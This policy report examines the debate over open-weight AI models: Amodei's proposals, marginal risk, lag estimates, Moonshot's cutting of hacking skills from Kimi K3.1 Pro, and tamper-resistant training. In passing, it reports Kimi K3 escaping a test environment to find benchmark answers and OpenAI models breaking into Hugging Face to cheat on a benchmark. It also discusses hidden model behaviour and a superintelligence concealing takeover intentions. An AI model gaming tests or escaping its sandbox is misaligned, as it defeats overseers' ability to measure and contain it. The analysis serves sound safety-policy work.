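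The second study needed access to the inside of the model. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that individual neurons are mostly understandable. A neuron in a language model produces a number, its activation, for each piece of text the model reads. Researchers have usually thought that most neurons mix unrelated concepts. For example, a neuron might have high positive activations on French text and strong negative ones on chemical formulas. It seems to have two jobs, but each side has only one if researchers treat positive and negative activations separately. Counting this way, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job.

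Chatbot services don't normally return activations, so an outsider couldn't have done this work through one. The developer of a closed model can record them, and Anthropic's researchers published a related finding about neurons in November. A developer could also run an outsider's code on its servers and return the results, but that would take staff time, and the developer would have to make sure the results didn't reveal too much about the model's design. With public weights, a sceptic can download the same model and check the 90% estimate without asking anyone.

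The researchers could have done both studies on closed models, but only with the developers' permission. Not needing permission is an advantage of open weights, particularly when a finding might embarrass the developer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also acknowledges this advantage, since some of the institute's own safety research requires access to weights.

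The studies give less support to the claim that openness produces safeguards, because neither produced a safeguard. They also don't show that researchers need the most capable models. Cammarata's question can be studied on a model well behind the frontier. Apollo's probably needs a stronger model, since a weak one may not reason about its training at all, but GLM-5.3 was strong enough, and it wasn't the best model available. Goodfire signed the letter.

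### Independence from a supplier

Companies that build on open weights can keep their data, adapt the model and avoid being tied to one provider. Amodei agrees with the signatories on these benefits, and the closure of Perspective API shows the risk of depending on one provider.

Running the best open models is difficult, however. K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the setup Mozilla lists for serving it uses at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Renting 64 chips at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost about $4,600 a day. Smaller models are weaker. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

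Most companies would therefore rent K3 from a hosting firm. They would still have some independence, because several firms can offer the same weights and customers can switch between them, but they would depend on Moonshot for the next version. In a November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that China is using open weights to make other countries dependent on its technology and has begun to charge for it.

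### Concentration of power

The signatories also argue that open weights keep control of AI out of a few companies' hands. Amodei replied that open weights are only a bit better in this respect, because they shift power to whoever has the most chips (Fortune, August 2026). He prefers rules that constrain the frontier companies while leaving room for open models.

Both have a point. A university that downloads K3 no longer needs a frontier company's permission to use a strong model, but it can't train K3's successor. There is a similar split on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access hundreds of models. Eight of its ten most-used models in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those were Chinese, yet closed providers took 96% of its model revenue between May and September 2025. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but open weights seem to spread the use of AI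 more widely than the income from it.

Amodei's alternative depends on a government willing and able to constrain companies such as Anthropic. People who distrust both the companies and the government will find open weights more reassuring.

### No recall and no monitoring

The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that the benefits are still too great to justify a prohibition. This argument is reasonable for a model with modest abilities, but much weaker for one that turns out after release to be good at something dangerous.

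The signatories don't directly answer the objection that nobody can monitor downloaded models. That objection also complicates their request that rules address demonstrated harms, because investigators may find the damage without learning which model the attacker used, so real harm from open models could be hard to demonstrate.

The alternative to monitoring is training the model to refuse, and this has worked poorly. In the joint British and American test, K3 helped with exploits and attacks without refusing. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but complied after the testers repeated the request a few times. Developers are working on safeguards that are harder to remove, and a reliable one would weaken both objections considerably.

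The lack of monitoring also keeps a self-hosted model private. So far nobody has found a way to monitor criminals' use of these models without also monitoring legitimate users such as hospitals.

### Amodei's reply

On July 27, Amodei answered accusations that Anthropic wanted a ban to protect its business. In a post for Anthropic, he said the company had never advocated one and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

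He worries most that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has, then use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. That danger is the same whether or not the weights are public. The most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. His secondary worry is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may increase these risks. But stopping American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

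He proposed three measures instead:

- **Chip controls.** The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling. Amodei argues that China can't build stronger models than America's without American chips.
- **Action on distillation.** The government should deter large-scale copying of American models. He thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the frontier but not past it.
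- **Mandatory safety tests.** Developers should have to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

He accepts that the tests would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks it might, since AI-designed biological weapons would threaten China too.

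Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers control and increase competition, at least for some uses. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He thought tests should settle those questions case by case.

The post leaves out what would happen to a model that fails the test. The developer of a closed model could add filters, monitor users or limit access, then apply again. The developer of an open model has fewer options, since users can remove most of its safeguards. The same test would therefore be harder for an open model to pass, and if all the strongest open models failed, mandatory testing would amount to a ban on them. That may be the right result if they are dangerous, but it would be fairer to acknowledge that possibility in advance.

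### Do these measures favour large firms?

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business model. He also said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. Fortune replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

Sacks is partly right about who would gain. Chip controls slow the Chinese companies that make most of the best open models, which small American firms use because they are cheap. Rules on distillation protect companies whose models are worth copying. Rules that are too broad could also stop a small American lab from training on a stronger model's answers, although Amodei wants to target only industrial-scale operations.

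How much testing would cost a small company depends on the exemption for less capable models. If a full set of tests costs $2 million, that is 4% of the budget of a company that spends $50 million a year, but only 0.02% for one that spends $10 billion. Most small companies would pay nothing, because their models aren't capable enough to need testing. A small company that made a very capable model would pay the full amount and might have to wait months for approval while a larger competitor sold its existing products.

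That doesn't make Amodei's argument insincere. He admitted that a ban on Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition, and he opposed it anyway. Anthropic would also have to take the tests. Nvidia has the opposite interest, and it also loses sales when the government restricts chips. A reader who discounts Amodei's view because of his business should discount the letter for the same reason.

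### Scott Alexander's case for waiting

The blogger Scott Alexander worries about superintelligent AI, but in his August Astral Codex Ten post, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he says he is neutral on open weights. He expects them to be unsustainable in the long run, but he doesn't want AI safety advocates to use up their political influence on banning them.

He argues that advocates should demand early action only where the first warning would come too late, because governments hate to prepare for threats but react strongly once something happens. A superintelligent AI that wanted to take over would hide its intentions until it was ready, so waiting for a warning would be fatal. By contrast, criminals who use open models to hack companies would cause visible damage first, and the public would then demand action.

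He applies the same reasoning to biological attacks. Most terrorists who have tried them killed nobody. He argues that AI should make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that even a small AI-assisted attack would probably lead to a ban. He admits that such attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so there might be no small attack before a huge one becomes possible.

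A ban after an attack would stop the next release, but it wouldn't remove the model the attacker used. Alexander's plan can still work if models improve gradually and the ban comes while public models are only slightly dangerous. It would also have to work in China, where an American ban has no force, and he doesn't explain how it would.

Alexander also sees value in open weights, which he thinks could let people own their AI instead of living under a company's rules. He criticises Amodei's statement as ambiguous. Amodei supports open models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

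### Hedlin's case for safer American models

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Simon Hedlin (2026) argues that the United States should compete in open models. If American companies leave the field, he writes, the world will use Chinese open models, some of which may be more dangerous. He argues that closed American models can't replace open ones because many users want something cheaper that they can modify and run themselves.

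He thinks the United States is well placed to make open models safer because it has many safety researchers and an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity. It could develop methods for removing dangerous skills from models and share those methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also expects negotiations to go better if both countries publish frontier models. Otherwise, China might see an American proposal for safety standards as an attempt to hold back Chinese industry.

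Hedlin makes three proposals. The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. Federal agencies that need customised models would prefer secure American open ones. Closed labs would sell distillation rights, so that smaller American labs could legally train on their models' answers. This last proposal would partly address the complaint that rules on distillation favour large firms, if closed labs were willing to sell the rights at a price small labs could afford.

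The plan would probably help ordinary users, many of whom would choose a safer American model if it were as good and as cheap. It would do less to stop criminals, who can pick the most permissive model available. It could make things worse if the American models were more capable than the Chinese ones and someone removed their safeguards. Paying for performance encourages developers to build more capable models, so the safety standard would have to be strict enough to deny payment to a strong model with weak protections.

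### Marginal risk

Suppose criminals break into 100 small companies a month with existing tools, and a newly published model would raise this to 120. The model's marginal risk is 20 break-ins a month. If another developer had published an equally capable model a week earlier, the number would already be 120, and the second release would add almost nothing.

This is a better measure than asking whether a model can do harm, since a search engine can help a criminal too. But it can understate risk that builds up over successive releases. If ten models each add five break-ins a month, the total rises from 100 to 150, yet every developer can truthfully say that its own release made little difference. Regulators therefore also need to compare today's risk with the risk at a fixed earlier date.

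How much risk K3 added also depends on which model it is compared with. K3 performed much worse than the leading American models in the joint test, but the testers had turned off those models' safeguards. Criminals normally have to use the public versions, which block many attacks. The fairer comparison is with GLM-5.2, an open model that criminals already had. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 steps on average and GLM-5.2 completed 11, so K3 added some risk.

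K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The simulation left out the staff and software that look for intruders on real networks, so the chance against a well-defended company would be lower.

The US government used marginal risk in its first major study of open weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restricting them. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. Its judgement applied to the models of 2024 and left open the possibility of restricting later ones.

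By February 2026 the concerns were more specific. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio acknowledged that open weights help researchers and users with few resources. They also warned that developers can't recall released weights, that people can remove safeguards more easily, and that misuse is harder to prevent and trace. The report describes evidence for governments but makes no policy recommendations, including on whether to restrict open weights.

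### How far behind are open models?

The time defenders have to prepare depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the lag in cyber ability was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

It reached the lower figure by giving models 70 hacking tasks of varying difficulty, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The higher figure comes from simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the networks, so the range applies only to the strongest open model.

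AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. But it warned that open models might not soon match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Open models were much cheaper to run. One long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude.

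In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured general ability instead. He defined an open model's lag as the number of days between its release and that of the first public closed model to reach its score on a common index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured the length of the tasks that models can complete.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
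| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open and closed models by length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, November 4, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index, when its weights came out | 64 days |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | The same model, 29 days later | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 177 days |

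Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 to 93 days only because 29 days passed without a better open model. An estimate made on the day of a big release will therefore be smaller than one made a month later. Raschka's figures also leave out models that companies keep for their own use, so the gap between open models and the best private ones may be wider.

His earlier figures don't show the gap narrowing steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in the same month as the NTIA's report, was 71 days behind. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon Ergo was 175. The gap in general ability was about as short in 2024 as it is now. The risk has grown mainly because a model two or three months behind the frontier can do far more now than such a model could in 2024.

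Alexander assumed that the closed frontier is about six months ahead and will stay that far ahead. AISI's cyber estimate is roughly consistent with this, but by Raschka's measure the warning before Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about two months, which gives a hospital little time to replace old software.

The gap could widen again. In November, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, because their developers were losing access to rented American chips and closed labs were getting better at preventing distillation. Claude Fable 5.2 then led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 65 points to 47 on another widely used index. The best open model was three points behind the leader on that index in September, but its makers have changed the tests since then, so some of the increase comes from the new scoring.

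### What governments have done since

The United States had not banned open-weight models by early December 2026. On August 4, White House officials told leading AI companies that open-weight models would be exempt from the administration's voluntary testing programme, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Amodei had wanted the opposite. The programme therefore covers models that are easier to control but not open-weight models, which can't be recalled.

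Congress has shown more interest in promoting American models and discouraging Chinese ones. In September it advanced a bill to encourage the use of US open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On November 20 a report by the Republican chairmen of two House committees recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The recommendations have no legal force, but Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* notes that a Homeland Security order already kept DeepSeek out of civilian agencies.

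The chairmen compared Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and removing it later cost billions. The comparison holds for price and speed of adoption. But a company can run a downloaded model on servers with no connection to China, and it can replace a model more easily than a phone network. The committee's better argument is that a model may have hidden behaviour that ordinary tests don't detect and self-hosting wouldn't remove.

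The administration has also considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. Officials hoped disclosure would discourage companies from using the models, without an outright restriction. In November, it wasn't clear whether the idea would become a rule.

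The government has gone furthest on chips, the first of Amodei's three measures. Since November 19, data centres outside China have needed a US licence to use advanced American chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule applies whether or not those companies publish their weights. Tom's Hardware reported that Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, had allegedly delayed its releases because it had less access to such chips.

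## Kimi K3.1 Pro and the attempt to make open models harder to misuse

While officials in Washington argued over Chinese open models, Moonshot tried to make its next one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less dangerous before publishing it. It removed hacking material from the model's training and measured the effect. On October 23, 2026, it launched the model, the successor to K3, in its own apps and paid service. It put the weights on Hugging Face on November 4, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

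### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, the late stage of training that improves a model's skill at particular tasks. Much of this was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in a simulated environment and training reinforces the behavior that worked. Moonshot found that these environments and the text for mid-training, the stage before post-training, included hacking material and vulnerability research. It removed this material from both and kept general coding, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

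The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that Moonshot did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to the company. Moonshot may also have had political reasons. The Chinese government had just proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware, and K3 had attracted attention in August by escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

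Moonshot measured the effect with xdev-bench-hard, an in-house test in which models find and exploit real software flaws in a controlled environment. The table combines scores from Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) and ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. ExploitGym is the benchmark OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on when they broke into Hugging Face.

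| Model | Weights | xdev-bench-hard | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | Private | 90.5% | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Open | 85.7% | – | – |
| K3.1 Pro as released | Open | 81.0% | 74.7% | 20.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 57.1% | 54.4% | 15.0% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 33.3% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | – | 91.0% | 34.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | – | 100% | 42.4% |

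### What the drop from 90.5% to 81% shows

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and moved it from ahead of DeepSeek's open model to behind it.

But K3 had solved only 33.3% of the tasks. The extra training would have added 57 percentage points without the cuts and added 48 with them, so Moonshot prevented only about a sixth of the increase. Its filter may have missed some hacking material, but most of the skill probably came from learning to program. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it fails and keep trying until something works, and it fixes ordinary bugs the same way.

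The drop matters even less to an attacker who needs to exploit only one flaw. If a company has two flaws like those in the test, and the attempts on them are independent, the released model would exploit at least one of them 96% of the time, compared with 99% for the version without the cuts.

Outsiders can test the released model, but they can't check the 9.5-point drop because the other version is still private. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praised Moonshot's frankness about the cuts but noted that the company's account was a launch post rather than a technical report. The overall rise since K3 is easier to believe. In the joint British and American test, K3 scored about 32% on ExploitBench, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes as a set of 41 exploit-writing tasks. K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on the same benchmark.

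Moonshot's standard also depends on how good closed models are. K3.1 Pro doesn't extend the frontier, because closed models are better at hacking. If closed models improve next year, Moonshot could publish a model as good as today's GPT-6 Astra and still keep its promise.

The cuts may have made the model less useful to defenders, because finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the user wants to fix it or exploit it. The model's general coding ability doesn't seem to have dropped much, since K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. To measure the loss in usefulness properly, Moonshot would have to compare the two versions on ordinary coding and on defensive work, such as reading an attack log.

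### Why filters protect a service but not a downloaded copy

A guard model is a separate program from the model it monitors. Moonshot can run one on its own service, but someone who downloads K3.1 Pro can leave it out, even if Moonshot supplies one with the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that further training can also weaken the refusals built into the model.

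The guard models that ROOST promotes can therefore help a company keep its K3.1 Pro chatbot from giving customers working exploits, but they don't stop a criminal who has the same weights.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, still see value in publishing guard models alongside weights. Guard models prevent accidents, discourage unskilled misusers and give small developers something to build on. Accidents are a concern because training even on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so a hospital that adapts an open model to its own records should retest the safeguards afterwards.

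Mistakes are also easier to undo on a hosted service. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

### Filtering the training data

If a model's training data contained nothing about a dangerous subject, an attacker has to train the model on that subject instead of recovering knowledge it already has. Filtering the data works best in pretraining, the first stage of training, because models get most of their knowledge there.

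The best evidence is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological hazards from a model's pretraining data and then tried to teach the model the subject. The filtered model was more than ten times as resistant to this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining, according to the *Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026). Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, and Tse and colleagues report no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

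The filter removed many harmless documents, as most filters for rare material do. If 10,000 of 100 million documents are dangerous, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly removes 1% of the rest will remove 9,500 dangerous documents and about a million harmless ones. Losing 1% of the data hardly matters if the losses are spread evenly, but the model will be worse at biology if most of them are biology papers.

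A filtered model can also use knowledge that someone gives it. The *Deep Ignorance* model could answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or scientific paper. Many models can now search the web for such material themselves. A filtered model may search badly, as people do outside their own field, but Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this in large models.

Results for other subjects are mixed. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out a whole scientific or technical field can provide a lasting safeguard, but that filtering does much less to change simpler habits, such as toxic language. OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss was ineffective. It is still unclear whether filtering can separate attack from defence in computer security, though K3.1 Pro's 81% is discouraging.

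*Deep Ignorance* is also weak evidence that K3.1 Pro would resist retraining. Moonshot started from K3, which had already finished pretraining, so the new model kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking. Moonshot's score measures the model as released and doesn't show how much hostile training it would take to regain the lost 9.5 points.

### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

In unlearning, a developer trains a finished model to give worse answers on an unwanted subject while trying to preserve its other abilities. This is cheaper than retraining from scratch on filtered data, but Tse and colleagues warn that it often hides knowledge instead of removing it. A user can also supply the missing information in a prompt.

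Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model's safeguards hard to remove. In one approach, the developer simulates attacks by repeatedly training a copy of the model towards harmful behaviour, then adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. Most methods prepare the model for only a narrow range of attacks, and a safeguard that survives one kind may fail against another.

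Bengio and colleagues report that the best of these methods resist only several hundred steps of hostile training when outside teams test them. A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. They took this finding from Casper and colleagues, and Stephen Casper was a lead writer of both documents, so it is not independent confirmation.

Researchers who develop these defences often report much better results, with resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. The gap is partly due to counting examples instead of steps, since 300 steps with 16 examples in a batch would use 4,800 examples. But outside teams have also broken defences that their inventors thought were strong, so a developer's own test isn't enough.

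Several hundred retraining steps are not much of an obstacle, since Casper and colleagues say that even thousands may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Retraining K3.1 Pro would cost far more, because its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at full precision, too much for any home computer. Most people therefore can't alter it themselves. But one well-equipped group could retrain it and publish the result for others, who would need only enough hardware to run it or a company willing to host it.

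The methods that last longest tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency. Some researchers have suggested teaching the model false information about dangerous procedures, so that it gives a wrong answer rather than none. This also has side effects, since changing one fact can disturb related ones, and a chemistry student might get a wrong answer to an innocent question.

Researchers have also tried a newer method that may suit hacking better, which is to confine chosen skills to separate modules during pretraining so that the developer can leave those modules out of the public weights. Moonshot could then publish the model without its hacking modules and offer the full version to vetted security teams through its own service. The method has so far worked only in small models.

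### Testing the worst case

A normal safety test checks how a model behaves as released. For an open model, the developer also needs to know what an attacker could turn it into, so the developer trains a private copy to be harmful, as an attacker would.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model for biological and cyber misuse and compared it with other open and closed models, as it described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The open models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

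OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities to those already available, but still judged the release safe. The marginal risk looked small because other open models had similar scores. The absolute scores are less comforting, since several downloadable models scored close to human experts on this test.

Worst-case testing doesn't reduce the model's useful skills, because the developer never releases the altered copy. But it takes computing power and expert time, and the developer has to keep the dangerous copy from leaking. Few developers seem to do it. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

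Tse and colleagues write that these tests give an upper bound on what an attacker could get from a model. That is true only if no attacker is better than the testers. A failed attack shows that one team couldn't succeed with the methods available at the time, but the weights will still be available when people find better methods. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at Mila, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe.

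### Releasing in stages

A developer can offer a model to a few trusted testers, then to paying customers on its own servers, and publish the weights last. At each stage before publishing the weights, it can watch how people use the model and still change its plans. This only delays users' access and doesn't remove any of the model's capabilities.

Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first had vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

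Moonshot waited 12 days after offering K3.1 Pro on its service before publishing the weights. That left some time to notice misuse, but on launch day Moonshot had promised to publish the weights by November 4. A developer that sets the date in advance is under pressure to keep it even if the early stages go badly. It would be safer to name the tests the model has to pass before the developer publishes its weights.

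A developer could also keep part of the model on its own servers while users run the rest. This makes the model slow because the two parts have to communicate for every token. Attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part of a small model, and Casper and colleagues say nobody knows how much harder this would be with a large one.

### What the two risk-management papers propose

Casper and colleagues set out 16 unsolved technical problems in training data, tamper resistance, testing altered models, staged release and tracing models after release. For example, a developer might put a hidden mark in the weights so that investigators can recognise an altered copy, but current marks can disappear after ordinary changes such as compressing the model.

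They also checked what developers report about safety. They looked at the most-downloaded 2025 models from ten organisations. The reports for six at least briefly mentioned filtering or curating data for safety, but only the gpt-oss report included tests of hostile training. None of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or tracing. Some developers may have used these methods without reporting them, but outsiders can't credit unreported work. They therefore mainly propose that developers be more open about their methods and test results, as well as their weights.

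The framework by Tse and colleagues is closer to a rulebook. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote it with Z.ai, and it appeared in November, after Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro. Developers who follow it place each model in one of three zones.

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from altered copies | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for problems |
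| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra safeguards | Restricts access or releases the model in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a line set for a particular danger, such as biological weapons | Suspends or postpones the release |

The zone depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after hostile training and how well society can cope with the harm. An open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't control access after release. Under the framework, developers should also repeat tests after major changes and consider how small risks add up over successive releases. Tracking risk across releases would catch the 48-point rise in one generation, which Moonshot's promise doesn't address.

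Z.ai has a commercial interest in rules that permit open releases, and the framework uses the company's own GLM-5.3 as a good example. But it also makes significant concessions against that interest, accepting that some models should stay private and that current safeguards are weak.

### Could a developer show that a release complies?

A developer could show that it had followed many of the framework's procedures by publishing its documentation, the dates of each stage and the results of an outside audit. It could also report on all five areas that Casper and colleagues examined, though their paper is a research agenda and sets no pass mark.

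Outsiders would find it harder to confirm what a developer had left out of the training data. A cryptographic proof could in principle show that training excluded certain material without revealing the rest of the data, but producing one for a model with billions of parameters would take far too much computing. People therefore have to rely on Moonshot's own account of what it removed.

Assigning K3.1 Pro to a zone is harder still, because Tse and colleagues ask for a holistic judgement and set no numerical limit for the green zone. The model is 25 points behind the best closed model on ExploitBench, which suggests a modest risk, but its 81% on xdev-bench-hard and its lead over GLM-5.3 suggest a more serious one. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about which zone it belongs in.

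To place a model in the green zone, a developer must also show that the risk from altered copies is acceptable. Testing can show that a model belongs in the red zone, but it can't prove that a model belongs in the green zone because no developer can test every possible alteration.

A narrower claim would be easier to test. Zhang recommends that developers describe the attacker before testing, including technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Moonshot could then claim, for example, that five experienced engineers with $100,000 and a month couldn't raise K3.1 Pro's ExploitGym score from 21% to more than 25%. Outside teams could try to do this before the release, and one success would disprove the claim.

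If ten teams tried and all failed, that would be useful evidence but not proof. At 95% confidence, an eleventh team of the same kind could still have up to a 26% chance of success. Once the weights are public, any number of teams can try, and the developer may never hear from the ones that succeed.
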